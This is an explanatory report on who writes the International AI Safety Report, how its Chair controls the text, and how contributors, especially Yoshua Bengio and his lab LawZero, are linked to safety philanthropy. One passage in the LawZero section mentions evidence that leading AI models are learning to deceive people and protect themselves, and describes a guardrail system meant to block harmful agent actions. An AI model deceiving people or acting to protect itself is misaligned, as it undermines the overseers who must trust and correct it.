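# Who Writes the International AI Safety Report, and How They Are Linked to Safety Philanthropy

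## The report, its editions and the funders of AI safety research

The International AI Safety Report is a series of reviews of the research on general-purpose AI, meaning systems that can do many kinds of tasks, such as writing text, producing code and generating images. The UK government commissioned the series in November 2023, at a summit of some 30 governments, and chose Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist in Montreal and winner of the Turing Award, to chair it. The Report's contributors summarise published research for ministers and officials, covering what AI can do, what harm it could cause and what might prevent that harm. They run no experiments for the Report. The UK government cited the practice of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) as an inspiration for the Report's rules.

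Governments present the Report as independent science. When the UK government published the first full edition, it stated in *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) that there was "no industry or government influence over the content". The Australian Government's *International AI safety report 2026* (2025), a web page last updated in June 2026, describes the second edition as the work of "independent experts". But a few private donors pay for much of the research that these experts review, and for some of the institutes that employ them. Several of those donors belong to effective altruism, a movement in which many people regard catastrophe from AI as one of the world's most pressing problems. Readers deciding how far to trust the Report therefore have reason to ask how many of its contributors have links to that money, and how much those links matter.

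### From Bletchley Park to the 2026 edition

The series goes back to the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in England, where on 1 November 2023 the governments present committed to building a shared evidence base on "frontier" AI, the most capable models of the day. The summit's chair set out the plan the next day in the UK government's *'State of the Science' Report to Understand Capabilities and Risks* (2023). Bengio would lead a group of academics, a panel of government representatives would advise him, and the UK would supply the staff. The report was to have a narrow scope, summarise research and recommend no policies. The think tank IAPS, in *The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI’s Risks*, credited the effort with achieving a great deal quickly, but noted that it involved few stakeholders and had a short first mandate.

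The UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024), which set out the rules for the first report, called for two versions within 2024. The interim version appeared on 17 May 2024, in time for a second summit, held in Seoul, and covered general-purpose AI more broadly. The accompanying summary, the UK government's *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI*, lists biased decisions, fraud and labour market disruption alongside the possibility that humanity loses control of AI, and notes that experts disagree about loss of control.

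The first full edition followed on 29 January 2025, a few weeks behind schedule, and was presented at the Paris summit in February. It covers what general-purpose AI can do, what risks it brings and what techniques can reduce them. Two shorter Key Updates came out that autumn because the field was moving too fast for one report a year, according to PR Newswire's *First Key Update of the International AI Safety Report released* (2025). The first, on 15 October, covered new capabilities and their risks. The second, on 25 November, examined technical safeguards and how developers and public institutions manage risk (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, *International AI Safety Report 2025*, 2025).

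The second full edition was published on 3 February 2026, shortly before a summit in India. It covers only "emerging risks", which Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) define as risks that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities. It leaves out bias, environmental impacts, privacy and copyright, which the 2025 edition covered. Bengio explains in the foreword that the scope is narrower because careful analysis is more valuable at the frontier, where uncertainty is high, and because a new scientific panel at the United Nations would look at AI more widely.

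That change is weak evidence of donors' influence, although the dropped topics are mostly not the catastrophic risks that these donors worry about. Governments had asked for a report on frontier AI in 2023, before Bengio had a writing team, so the 2026 edition is closer to the original commission than the 2025 edition was. The UN panel that Bengio co-chairs with the journalist Maria Ressa is weaker evidence against donors' influence than this history. The panel released a preliminary report on 1 July 2026 that covers seven domains, including human rights and child safety, according to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026). But in *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence*, Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) found that this report also emphasizes frontier AI and catastrophic risk, and gives much less attention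 to the harms that existing systems do.

### Who does what

The Chair, Bengio, is ultimately responsible for the Report and makes the final decisions on its content. A writing team drafts it. The 2026 team had 33 people, with Stephen Clare, an independent researcher, and Carina Prunkl of the French research institute Inria as lead writers. An Expert Advisory Panel comments on the drafts. For the 2026 edition, 29 countries, the UN, the EU and the OECD each nominated one panel member (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, *International AI Safety Report 2026*). The United States took part at Bletchley Park but is not on the 2026 list of nominating countries. The Chair also selects researchers as senior advisers to review the draft. The 24 advisers in 2026 included the economist Daron Acemoglu and the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton. The secretariat runs the process, with nine staff at the UK's AI Security Institute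 (AISI) and five at Mila, the Quebec AI institute that Bengio founded.

The "over 100 experts" often mentioned in official descriptions include people who advised or commented on the report but did not write it.

### Effective altruism and safety philanthropy

Effective altruism is a movement that seeks to do the most good per unit of money or effort. A group of Oxford academics coined the name in 2011. Campos and Schiff, in *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector*, trace the movement to converging interests in reasoning better, giving to charity more efficiently, and making sure that human civilisation thrives in the long run. Its adherents also give to global health and farm animal welfare. Only part of the movement puts AI first, but that part has become very influential in AI safety funding.

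Safety philanthropy, the category that matters most for counting links, is distinct from the effective altruism movement. It covers every private donor or foundation that pays for work on severe AI risk, inside the movement or outside it. It also began earlier. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute was founded in 2000 to speed up human-level AI, turned to the dangers in 2005, and relied on gifts from a small circle of donors years before anyone spoke of effective altruism. Larger donors arrived around 2015. Open Philanthropy, the foundation now called Coefficient Giving, started its AI risk programme soon afterwards, and Campos and Schiff date the movement's rise within the field to the same period. Campos is something of an insider, since he is listed as an informal reviewer of the Report's 2026 edition.

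Many people in safety philanthropy have never accepted the effective altruist label, and counting only effective altruists would leave out large donors with the same concerns.

### The main funders

Coefficient Giving is by far the largest funder. It grew out of a partnership between GiveWell, which evaluates charities, and Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, who still provide most of its money. It took its present name in November 2025. In *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026), it reports totals for AI safety of $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and says it is on course for more than $1 billion in 2026. In August 2026 alone it committed $352 million, more than the $330 million that Campos and Schiff count for all the years up to 2023.

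Two other funders have roots in effective altruism. The Long-Term Future Fund started in 2017 as a project of the Centre for Effective Altruism. It makes grants of $5,000 to $200,000 to individuals and new projects, so it is a likely source of funding early in a researcher's career. Longview Philanthropy, which the barrister Natalie Cargill founded in 2018, mainly advises wealthy donors on where to give. Observers usually count it as part of the movement, regardless of how its clients describe themselves.

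The Survival and Flourishing Fund distributes the money of Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, and most of its grants go to reducing existential risk from AI. Many effective altruists share that aim, but the fund is harder to classify as an effective altruist funder because it follows Tallinn's own priorities, which include speed limits and off-switches for AI.

Schmidt Sciences, the foundation of Eric and Wendy Schmidt, is outside the movement. It mostly funds academic research, and its wider AI programme includes work to make AI more capable. The Future of Life Institute, co-founded by MIT professor Max Tegmark, is also separate. Elon Musk gave it $10 million in 2015, and Bengio signed the open letter it published in 2023 for a pause in AI development.

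The figures below are Coefficient Giving's own totals where it reports them. The rest come from the *AI safety funder bulletin* (2026), a digest on the Effective Altruism Forum whose numbers are often best guesses.

| Funder | Relation to effective altruism | AI safety giving, 2025 | Expected, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | Rooted in it | $351 million | Over $1 billion |
| Longview Philanthropy | Usually counted with it | Over $60 million | About $350 million |
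| Survival and Flourishing Fund | Overlapping aims, one donor | About $35 million | $20–40 million, partly for other causes |
| Schmidt Sciences | Outside | About $10 million | About $20 million |
| Long-Term Future Fund | Began inside it | About $3 million a year | No separate estimate |
| Future of Life Institute | Separate body | Not in the bulletin | Not in the bulletin |

Some of these numbers are uncertain. The Longview forecast doubles the $177 million by which the total on Longview's website grew over half a year. The Long-Term Future Fund has not published a payout report for a long time. The bulletin's own estimate of $400 million for Coefficient Giving in 2025 is the sum of public grants from two of the organisation's funds.

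Even so, Coefficient Giving accounts for roughly 70% of the 2025 money from all the funders in the bulletin. Its share is expected to fall to about 56% in 2026, partly because the OpenAI Foundation, a non-profit with a large stake in OpenAI, enters with an estimated $250 million. These shares leave out government grants and AI companies' spending on their own safety teams, and they count some money twice when it passes from one funder to another. *Who Funds the Watchdogs*, an unsigned newsletter, puts Coefficient Giving's share much lower, at 30 to 40% of all tracked funding. But it counts only about $336 million from the organisation since 2017, while Coefficient Giving's totals for 2024 and 2025 alone come to $519 million.

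### Four meanings of "independent"

The UK government's assurance in 2025 covered influence from industry and from governments. "Independent" can mean at least two more things, and a report can be independent in one sense but not in another.

Freedom from government direction means that no minister or official decides what the text contains. The UK commissioned the Report, houses much of its secretariat and holds the copyright, but Bengio and colleagues state that the writing team under the Chair "jointly had full discretion" over the content. The IPCC is arguably more exposed to government direction, because governments approve its Summary for Policymakers line by line. Tucker and colleagues call this approval the IPCC's sharpest independence problem. The Report's nominees can object to a passage, but the Chair decides whether to change it.

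Industry money is easier to check than influence, because payments, jobs and shareholdings leave records. But it is hard to decide how far to trace the money, since a researcher who has never taken any from an AI company may still rely on a foundation whose donors own part of one. Moskovitz's fortune comes from Facebook. Tallinn led an early $124 million investment round in Anthropic, a leading AI company, and Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Open Philanthropy, joined Anthropic's staff in January 2025. The newsletter that reports the investment and the hire found no evidence that Karnofsky's job has affected any grant.

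Neither the 2025 assurance nor the 2026 statement mentions private donors, so neither addresses dependence on a single donor network. Redwood Research shows what such dependence can look like. Redwood, a non-profit safety laboratory that had received a total of about $25 million from Open Philanthropy, reported revenue of $10 million in 2023 and $22,060 in 2024. Its tax filing doesn't explain the drop, and a grant may simply have ended. Coefficient Giving's staff have since recommended more than $70 million for it over two years. A grantee in that position knows that its funder's opinion matters without being told. The founder of Coordinal Research, another safety group, described the field in May 2026 as having "effectively one big funder, and your job is to convince them", though the founder's own request for $1 million had failed.

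The last meaning is freedom from a shared prior outlook, and funding is a poor guide to that. In 2023 the philosopher Seth Lazar and the sociologist Alondra Nelson criticised AI safety as a "near-monoculture"; Nelson is now one of the Report's senior advisers. Tucker and colleagues make a related complaint about the UN panel, whose priorities, they argue, mirror the research agendas of its most prominent members. They object that the panel never explained how it ranked its topics, so nobody can tell whether the ranking reflects considered judgement or just who happened to be on the panel. They don't doubt those members' integrity.

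People can hold similar views about AI without sharing a donor. Hinton came to his fears about AI after years at Google, and left the company in 2023 because of them. Having the same donor also doesn't prevent disagreement. Campos and Schiff describe a long quarrel within safety philanthropy over whether Open Philanthropy's $30 million grant to OpenAI made the world safer or more dangerous, and another over whether to halt AI development or use advanced models to do the safety research. When people do share their donor's views, it is usually unclear whether the funding or the opinion came first, because a donor who fears catastrophe from AI will look for researchers who already fear it.

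## What appointment papers and contracts show about who controls the text

Formally, the Chair controls the text of the Report. A UK minister appoints the Chair, who picks the writers and makes the final decisions on what they write. Everyone else who sees a draft, including the experts whom governments nominate, can only comment on it. The evidence comes from a February 2024 rulebook, a handful of contract notices and the Report's front matter. These documents are good evidence of who has authority but much weaker evidence of how people have used it, since none of them includes a draft or a reviewer's comment.

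### The Chair's appointment

The governments at Bletchley Park agreed to support a report, but the UK government, as host of the summit, commissioned Bengio on its own. The fullest public description of the job is in *International Resource* (2025), an April 2025 contract notice from the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), then AISI's parent department. DSIT officials describe Bengio as a "direct Ministerial Appointment", a British term for a post that a minister fills without the open competition usual for public bodies. The appointment first covered 2024/2025, and the Secretary of State then agreed to a further 12 months so that Bengio could deliver the next edition. A Conservative government made the original choice and a Labour one extended it, so the appointment doesn't look like one party's project.

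According to the notice, the Chair determines the Report's final scope, selects the writing group and senior advisers, manages the drafting, reviews the result and convenes the Panel. The Chair also leads in promoting the Report to policymakers and the media. The Chair's most important power appears in the rulebook that the UK government published for the first report. The Chair takes advice from the Panel but has "final decision-making authority" over the content, including the wording of the final version.

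That is a lot of authority for one person. The Report's Chair chooses the team, whereas the co-chairs of the UN's scientific panel on AI work with members whom, as Tucker and colleagues describe, member states appoint from the Secretary-General's shortlist. If a network of donors did influence the Report, it would therefore most likely do so through the Chair or the people the Chair selects. A Panel member or outside reviewer with the same links would have far less opportunity to influence it.

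Ministers can still influence the chair through their power to renew the appointment. Bengio's extension was for a single year, and a chair who wants to produce another edition has some reason to keep ministers content. Neither the rulebook nor the notices set out grounds for removing a chair partway through an edition.

### The contracts with Mila

AISI runs the secretariat but does not hire the writers itself. The UK government has twice paid Mila to help produce the Report, both times without inviting competing bids.

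The first contract, for £200,000, dates from 16 August 2024. The UK government awarded it without competition, stating that only Mila could supply the services "owing to technical reasons", and gave no further detail. The form lists price as the award criterion, but with only one bidder, price can't have had much effect on the choice. The contract covers a final report and "an interim publication", although the interim report had come out three months earlier.

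The second contract is larger and much better explained. DSIT announced on 23 April 2025 that it intended to pay Mila £720,000. The award notice, published under the same title on 19 May, confirmed the supplier and price, set a wait of eight working days before signing, and gave estimated contract dates of 3 June 2025 to 31 March 2026. Mila's task was to find, contract, employ and pay the people who would produce the Report, including the technical specialists who write it and the designers, proofreaders and copy editors.

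DSIT gave two reasons for contracting directly with Mila. Officials called Mila a global leader in AI safety research, with the largest concentration of academic researchers in deep learning. They also considered it "essential" that the writers answer to Bengio as Chair, and argued that only a contract through his own institute could create that direct link.

The accountability argument is somewhat circular, since a minister had chosen Bengio and officials then cited that choice as a reason to choose Mila. Contracting with Mila is still a reasonable way to keep the government at a distance, because the writers work for the Chair rather than for civil servants, as they would have if AISI had employed them.

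This arrangement removes a check on the Chair. The same person selects the writers, has authority over their text, and founded the organisation that pays them. DSIT's officials recommended Mila on the ground that Bengio had "tailored the organisation to best complement his research". That may well make the team efficient, but it is a reason for concern for a reader worried about a shared prior outlook. The link between Chair and institute may also have been looser than it appears from the notice. Officials called Bengio Mila's director in April 2025, but by the launch in February 2026 his title there was scientific advisor, according to AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks*.

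DSIT also recorded that it had prepared a conflicts assessment for the contract, which it did not publish with the notice.

### How a draft becomes the Report

The 2026 edition began with a planning phase from February to July 2025. The Chair had two advisers during those months, Daniel Privitera of the KIRA Center and Sören Mindermann of Mila, who both stayed on as consultants to the Report team. Bengio writes in the foreword that the decision to narrow the scope to emerging risks followed "extensive consultation", but he does not name the people who took part.

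The writers then drafted their sections. Bengio and colleagues describe a first round of review in which outside specialists in each subject read the early drafts, before the team had a single consolidated text. The consolidated draft then went to the Panel, the senior advisers, and representatives of industry and civil society. Eighteen companies took part, including Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, so developers of leading AI models commented on a report about those models' risks.

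The writing team, chapter leads, lead writers and Chair then considered the comments and incorporated them "where appropriate". Bengio and colleagues don't define "appropriate". Reviewers, including companies, senior advisers and government nominees, can argue for a change but can't insist on one, and they have no right of appeal.

Panel members, unlike the other reviewers, have a right to put their disagreement on record in the report. Under the 2024 rules, the Panel meets at least twice for each report, and the Chair and the secretariat try to bring its members to agreement. If they fail, the Chair decides. Members then see a near-final version, and any who still disagree can have their view recorded in a footnote or an appendix. Ireland's representative used this right in the interim report to object that its general tone was "excessively negative", according to *The Future of International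 Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks* (2024), a Carnegie Endowment for International Peace paper by Pouget, Dennis and colleagues. Recording a dissent lets readers see it but does not change the rest of the text. The rules give no similar right to senior advisers or to writers overruled by the Chair.

The UK government wrote these rules for the first report and said in them that they should be reviewed and updated before any later one. There is little sign that this happened. The page that hosts the rules, the UK government's *International AI Safety Report* (2024), still described the same dissent procedure when it was updated in July 2025, after work on the second edition had begun. So the 2026 edition probably followed the old rules, although its front matter doesn't mention dissent.

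Official descriptions of the Panel have changed more than its powers have. In 2024 the UK government wrote that work on the interim report "was overseen" by the Panel. The 2026 edition has a note that the Panel "provided technical feedback only". The later description fits the rulebook better, because the Panel has been advisory from the start.

| Who | Who chooses them | Power over the text |
|---|---|---|
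| Chair | UK Secretary of State | Final say on scope, writers and wording |
| Writing team | Chair | Drafts the text and weighs comments, under the Chair |
| Expert Advisory Panel | Governments, the EU, the OECD and the UN | Comments; members can have a dissent recorded |
| Senior advisers | Chair | Comment and advise |
| Companies and civil society groups | No published rule | Comment |
| Secretariat | AISI and Mila | Collates the Panel's comments, coordinates edits, advises the Chair |

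The secretariat may be more influential than its formal powers suggest. Under the rules, its staff gather the Panel's comments and coordinate the edits. They also advise the Chair on which writers to recruit and how to make the Report suitable for a policy audience. The Chair can ignore this advice, but whoever sorts a long list of comments for a busy chair can affect which ones get a careful reading. Most of the secretariat works for the UK government. If that government has influenced particular passages, it most plausibly did so through the secretariat's handling of comments, though the published papers contain no example of this.

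### The comparison with the IPCC

The Report's rules draw on the IPCC's practice but leave out its best-known step, in which representatives of 195 governments approve each Summary for Policymakers line by line. Scientists in IPCC working groups write the much longer underlying report, relying on peer-reviewed research. According to Pouget and colleagues, a full IPCC cycle usually takes five to seven years.

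A government that dislikes a sentence in an IPCC summary can hold out for a different one, whereas with the AI Report it can have its nominee complain and perhaps add a footnote. No one outside the team separately approves the Report's executive summary, the part ministers are most likely to read.

The IPCC's line-by-line approval commits governments to the findings, which makes it harder for them to disown the science later. But the process is slow, and critics have accused the IPCC of softening its predictions about the effects of climate change to reach political compromise. A report on AI that took five years would be too out of date to be useful by the time it was published. Bengio's team can publish every year without any government's consent, but governments don't have to accept what it writes. The 2026 edition carries a disclaimer that it does not necessarily represent the views of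 the governments that supported it.

Under the IPCC's method, almost 200 governments with different interests would probably notice if the summary leaned towards one funder's priorities. But they would also bring their own priorities, and some would be defending large AI industries. The Report does not use this method, and relies instead on the Chair's judgement and willingness to listen to people who disagree.

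There is a small dispute over who set these rules, though the Chair has the same powers either way. The UK government says the Chair and the Panel agreed them. Pouget and colleagues say the UK set them "unilaterally" and granted "full editorial control to the chair". Two of the people behind that account, Kwan Yee Ng and Scott Singer, were on the 2026 writing team, so it comes partly from insiders. The two versions could both be true if British officials wrote the rules and the Panel accepted them afterwards.

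### Testing the claim of "full discretion"

The claim that the writing team "jointly had full discretion" over the 2026 edition is accurate if it means that no government or company could veto a passage. The rulebook gives nobody outside the team a veto, the contract makes the writers answerable to the Chair, and the front matter describes every outside reviewer as a source of feedback.

The word "jointly" is harder to reconcile with the rules. A team that shared full discretion would settle its disagreements together, but the rulebook has the Chair settle them. In practice the writers may have agreed on everything, and a chair who overruled respected colleagues too often would soon lose them. Even so, the writers' discretion depends on the Chair's consent. It would be more accurate to say that the Chair had full discretion and shared it with the writers.

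The abstract of the 2026 edition states the claim even more loosely. It refers to over 100 contributing experts and then attributes full discretion to "these independent experts" collectively. Read literally, that includes Panel members and senior advisers, who could only comment. The rules support the claim only for the writing team.

The UK government's assurance that neither industry nor government influenced the 2025 edition goes further than the evidence. On the same page, it credited industry leaders with "valuable input" and said that the Chair and writers had included feedback where needed. Input that changes a text is influence in the ordinary sense. The government could fairly have claimed that neither industry nor any government had control. The 2026 wording about discretion is closer to that claim.

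Governments also set some limits in the 2023 commission, before any writer started work. Every full edition has followed the ban on policy recommendations. The limits on subject matter have been less strict, and the scope widened in the first full edition and narrowed again in the second. These changes suggest that Bengio, as Chair, can change the scope and did so in both editions.

Some other signs of government ownership matter less than they appear to, because none gives an official the right to alter the text. The Crown owns the 2026 edition, which has a DSIT report number and a foreword by the UK's AI minister. In its *Fourth progress report*, the AI Safety Institute (AISI) listed the interim edition among its own products and wrote that "we published" it. These signs show that the UK government regards the Report as its own achievement and would be embarrassed by a bad one. Crown ownership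 matters even less once an edition is published, because the licence lets anyone reuse the text.

### Who paid for the Report

The two Mila contracts add up to £920,000. A separate contract for translating the 2025/26 edition was worth £62,820, according to Contracts Finder (2025), the UK government's contracts database. That brings the known purchases to just under £1 million. This excludes the salaries of the nine AISI staff in the 2026 secretariat, and the notices don't show whether the Mila contracts also covered the five secretariat staff there.

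No private donor appears in these papers as a funder of the Report itself. DSIT is the only buyer in the notices, and the 2026 front matter thanks companies and civil society organisations for their reviews without naming any of them as a sponsor. On this evidence the Report is publicly funded, and these papers do not support a claim that safety philanthropy paid for it.

Contract notices record what a government bought, but nobody has published a full account of what the work cost and who paid for it. The first Mila contract postdates the interim report, and its notice doesn't show whether any of the £200,000 paid for work already done. The planning phase for the 2026 edition also began about four months before the second contract. Public money may have covered both periods in some other way.

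£720,000 was too little to employ all 33 members of the 2026 writing team full time. Divided equally, it comes to about £21,800 each for ten months, before Mila paid any designers or proofreaders. The notices don't show how Mila divided the money. The lead writers probably did far more work than most of the others, and some members may have taken no fee. But many of the 33 must have had other income, most likely a salary from a university, think tank or research institute, and that employer in effect subsidised the Report by letting them work on it.

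Private money could support work on the Report without appearing in any of its contracts. A foundation that pays a researcher's salary at a think tank has paid for some of the hours the researcher spends on a chapter, even if it didn't know about the chapter. That doesn't give the foundation a say over the text, but it means "publicly funded" describes the contracts more accurately than all the work behind the Report.

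### After March 2026

Many of these arrangements have since changed or expired. Bengio's extended appointment covered the 2025/2026 edition, which appeared in February 2026, and the Mila contract was due to end on 31 March. As of early December 2026, there appears to be no public record of a further extension, a new contract with Mila or a third edition.

That silence is suggestive but not conclusive. DSIT announced the Chair's extension and the next contract within three months of the first full edition, whereas ten months have now passed since the second without a similar announcement. But the UK government has been slow with its paperwork before. The notice for the first Mila contract came nine months after Bengio's commission. The government has also said that "future reports" will appear on the Report's website, but gave no dates.

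On 22 July 2026, Andy Burnham's new government announced that it would split the work of DSIT, the department that sponsored the Report, among other departments. According to the Cabinet Office's *Machinery of Government changes* (2026), responsibility for AISI moves to the Cabinet Office, which supports the Prime Minister and coordinates policy across government. The Report probably did not influence the decision. In Times Higher Education's *Loss of DSIT opens door to ‘fundamental policy redesign’* (2026), a former ministerial adviser took the closure as a sign that the government wanted a "fresh start" on science funding.

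If AISI still runs the secretariat for a third edition, the civil servants who handle the Panel's comments will sit closer to the Prime Minister than before. The Cabinet Office is also taking over AI strategy, and a new AI Taskforce at the centre of government has the job of finding opportunities for growth. The reorganisation does not change the Chair's formal powers, but it brings the Report's administrators nearer to officials with a stake in how AI looks to the public. The Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026) records that Jade Leung stepped back as AISI's chief technology officer and the Prime Minister's adviser on AI at the end of September to become AISI's vice-chair.

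In January 2025 the UK government promised to provide the secretariat until the participating countries agreed on "a suitable long-term international home". Pouget and colleagues had already named the network of national AI safety institutes, the OECD and the International Science Council as candidates. They found drawbacks in each, such as the network's uncertain future and the Science Council's weaker funding. A move would reopen the question of who appoints the Chair, and a body with many member states would be unlikely to leave that decision to one UK minister.

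The UN's panel may also meet some of the demand for such a report. Its next annual report is due before governments meet in New York in May 2027, according to Mila. Governments could decide that one annual review is enough, although Pouget and colleagues argued for two, saying that a body answering to every UN member would struggle to be both quick and independent.

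## The Chair's funders and other posts

Bengio's links to safety philanthropy matter more than any other contributor's because, as Chair, he controls the text. The UK government announced his appointment on 2 November 2023. By then, safety philanthropists had made one large grant towards his research, which should have run out about two years before the appointment. They gave much more when he founded LawZero, a non-profit AI laboratory, while still chairing the Report.

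### Links before the appointment

The large grant came from Open Philanthropy, as Coefficient Giving was then called. It recommended $2.4 million over four years for AI safety research at Mila, according to its *Montreal Institute for Learning Algorithms* (2017). Bengio and his co-investigators at the Université de Montréal got $1.6 million, and Joelle Pineau and Doina Precup of McGill University got the rest. Open Philanthropy dates the award to July 2017, while Good Ventures' *Montreal Institute for Learning Algorithms* gives May, but both dates are more than six years before the appointment.

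Open Philanthropy wanted to produce researchers as well as research. Its staff believed many of the most talented people in machine learning spent time in Bengio's lab before moving elsewhere, and they hoped his students would talk about safety with the foundation's advisers and other grantees. Bengio could choose his own safety projects, but the staff wrote that they would probably not renew the grant if he spent half or more of it on directions they didn't find promising.

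That gave the foundation some influence over what the lab studied, though probably not much, because Mila didn't badly need the money. Open Philanthropy called the lab "already fairly well-funded". Bengio had told the foundation's staff that $400,000 a year was the most he could use productively on safety research, and they gave him that amount. Some months earlier, Google had announced $3.36 million for a Mila team under Bengio, according to *Google Is Stepping Up Its Giving for Artificial Intelligence* (2016). If grants shape a researcher's opinions, Google's grant is relevant too.

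Open Philanthropy later gave Mila another $237,931 for a project on whether AI systems could be conscious and deserve moral consideration. This grant probably also came before the appointment, because Mila's partners included Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, which closed in April 2024. Open Philanthropy also awarded Mila $2 million over two years for safety research, but its *Mila AI Safety Research* is undated. A $50,000 grant to Mila for a workshop on human-level AI is also undated. The four grants total about $4.7 million, but only the $1.6 million was specifically for Bengio's group.

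Bengio's public links to the Future of Life Institute in this period were through events and letters. He attended its conference in January 2017, and in March 2023 he signed its open letter calling for a pause of at least six months. Two months later he signed a one-sentence statement from the Center for AI Safety, another non-profit, that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Signing a letter creates no financial tie, but it makes the signatory's views public, so ministers knew Bengio's position on catastrophic risk when they chose him.

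| Date | Link | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| **Before November 2023** | | |
| 2017 | Open Philanthropy grant to Mila for safety research | $2.4 million, of which $1.6 million for Bengio's group |
| After July 2017, probably before the appointment | Open Philanthropy grant to Mila on AI consciousness | $237,931 |
| March and May 2023 | Open letter and statement on AI risk | None |
| **After November 2023** | | |
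| June 2025 | Founding donations to LawZero | About $30 million |
| August 2025 | Gates Foundation grant to LawZero | Took the total above $35 million |
| February 2026 | Alignment Project grant to LawZero announced | Up to £697,756 |
| September 2026 | Canadian and German funding for LawZero | Up to C$300 million |
| **Date unclear** | | |
| | Open Philanthropy grants to Mila for safety research and a workshop | $2.05 million |

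### Whether the funding changed Bengio's mind

Bengio seems to have changed his mind about AI risk twice, once shortly before the 2017 grant and once long after it.

The evidence for the earlier change is mostly hearsay. In *MILA gets a grant for AI safety research*, a 2017 discussion on the forum LessWrong, one commenter remembered Bengio being "pretty dismissive of the whole issue" at a conference three years before, and thought the Future of Life Institute's conference had since changed his mind. Another commenter gave much of the credit to David Krueger, a student of Bengio's who ran AI safety meetups at Mila. These recollections would be weak evidence alone, but Open Philanthropy's staff also wrote that they had found "significant overlap" between Bengio's perspective on AI safety and their own in conversations before the award. At least some of his interest therefore came before their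 funding.

Safety philanthropy may still have played a part. A donor can affect a researcher's opinion without paying the researcher, for instance by funding conference organisers. Open Philanthropy's *Future of Life Institute* lists $626,000 in general support for the institute between 2017 and 2020, though this doesn't show that the foundation paid for the 2017 conference. According to the LessWrong thread, Krueger was also working with 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation in the effective altruism movement, to help people enter AI safety. Before any of the movement's money reached his lab, Bengio may well have heard its arguments from people he knew.

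According to ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), Bengio dates his change of view to January 2023. OpenAI had released ChatGPT two months earlier. He has said that he changed research direction that year because private laboratories were moving so fast towards human-level AI. In May he told the BBC that he felt "lost" over his life's work, and in July he argued in *The Economist* that the risk of catastrophe called for immediate action.

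The new models explain Bengio's alarm more simply than the 2017 grant does. His alarm came more than five years after the grant, when the money had presumably run out. Hinton, who worked for Google, became publicly alarmed in the same months.

The grant could still have had a small effect on Bengio's views. Students who had spent four years on safety research, and talked to others who did, could have made it easier for him to take the arguments seriously once the models improved, which is roughly what Open Philanthropy hoped for. His own account can't rule this out, because people are often poor judges of what changed their minds. But according to the public record, the funding came after he first became interested and well before he became alarmed, and it looks more like support for an existing interest than the source of his present views.

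### LawZero

Bengio launched LawZero in Montreal on 3 June 2025, 19 months after his appointment and during the planning phase for the 2026 edition. Its researchers are building a system called Scientist AI, which would make predictions about the world without pursuing goals of its own. It could be used as a guardrail for AI agents, estimating the chance that an agent's next action would cause harm and blocking the action if that chance were too high.

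Donors gave LawZero about $30 million at the start. SiliconANGLE's *AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio launches nonprofit LawZero AI lab* (2025) names Tallinn and Schmidt Sciences among them, and Zeff's *Yoshua Bengio launches LawZero, a nonprofit AI safety lab* (2025) adds Open Philanthropy and the Future of Life Institute. Neither article lists how much each donor gave. A Gates Foundation grant in August took the total above $35 million, according to LawZero (2025).

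These gifts are easy to miss in the usual records. Tallinn's Survival and Flourishing Fund lists no grant to LawZero, the Chair's organisation, in its 2025 or 2026 rounds, so he presumably gave in some other way.

While the Report's team wrote the 2026 edition, Bengio, the Chair, was running LawZero, a laboratory funded by donations, probably mostly from safety philanthropy. He needed to raise more, because he expected the first $30 million to pay for about 18 months of basic research, which would have taken LawZero to the end of 2026.

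LawZero gives Bengio a stake in the Report's subject that the 2017 grant did not. Its case for funding rests on evidence that leading AI models are learning to deceive people and to protect themselves, and the Report's writers assess much of the same evidence. If they find it convincing, LawZero becomes easier to fund. For two years before LawZero existed, Bengio had argued in public that AI could be catastrophic, so LawZero can't be the reason he holds that view. But it could make him slower to give it up, because he would lose more by deciding that the risk had been exaggerated than a chair with no laboratory would.

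Any scientist who assesses research in their own field has some interest of this sort. A climate scientist's grants, for example, depend on governments taking climate change seriously. Bengio differs in having the final say over the document. The timing also matters a little, because the decision to narrow the 2026 edition to emerging risks, which LawZero works on, was made while he was setting up LawZero. But the narrower scope also fits the original commission, which is enough to explain it without LawZero.

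Since the 2026 edition came out, LawZero has become much less dependent on donors. In February 2026 the Government of Canada's *Canada and Germany sign AI joint declaration and launch Sovereign Technology Alliance* (2026) named LawZero's work as a possible area of cooperation. The Logic's *Ottawa will back LawZero as Bengio's research lab seeks money to expand* reported that the laboratory couldn't yet say how much it was asking for. On 16 September the two governments announced up to C$300 million for the laboratory, according to LawZero (2026). It plans to spend the money on researchers, a Berlin office and computing infrastructure in Canada, according to BetaKit's *Yoshua Bengio's LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany* (2026).

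At recent exchange rates, that is about six times the total donors had given. If the governments pay it in full, they will have supplied more than 80% of LawZero's announced funding. Any concern about funders' influence on a third edition under Bengio would then apply to the Canadian and German governments at least as much as to Open Philanthropy. LawZero has said that it is a non-profit so that it is insulated from "market and government pressures", but that insulation will be harder to maintain if two governments provide most of its funding.

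### The Alignment Project

LawZero also has a grant from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), which runs the Report's secretariat. The grant comes through the Alignment Project, a fund for research on how to make AI systems behave as people intend. AISI launched the fund on 30 July 2025 with over £15 million, according to its *Announcing the Alignment Project* (2025). Researchers could apply for grants of up to £1 million and for computing time, including up to £5 million in cloud credits, the technology news site DIGIT reported. Private funders also offered venture capital, which Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* describes as money for commercial products.

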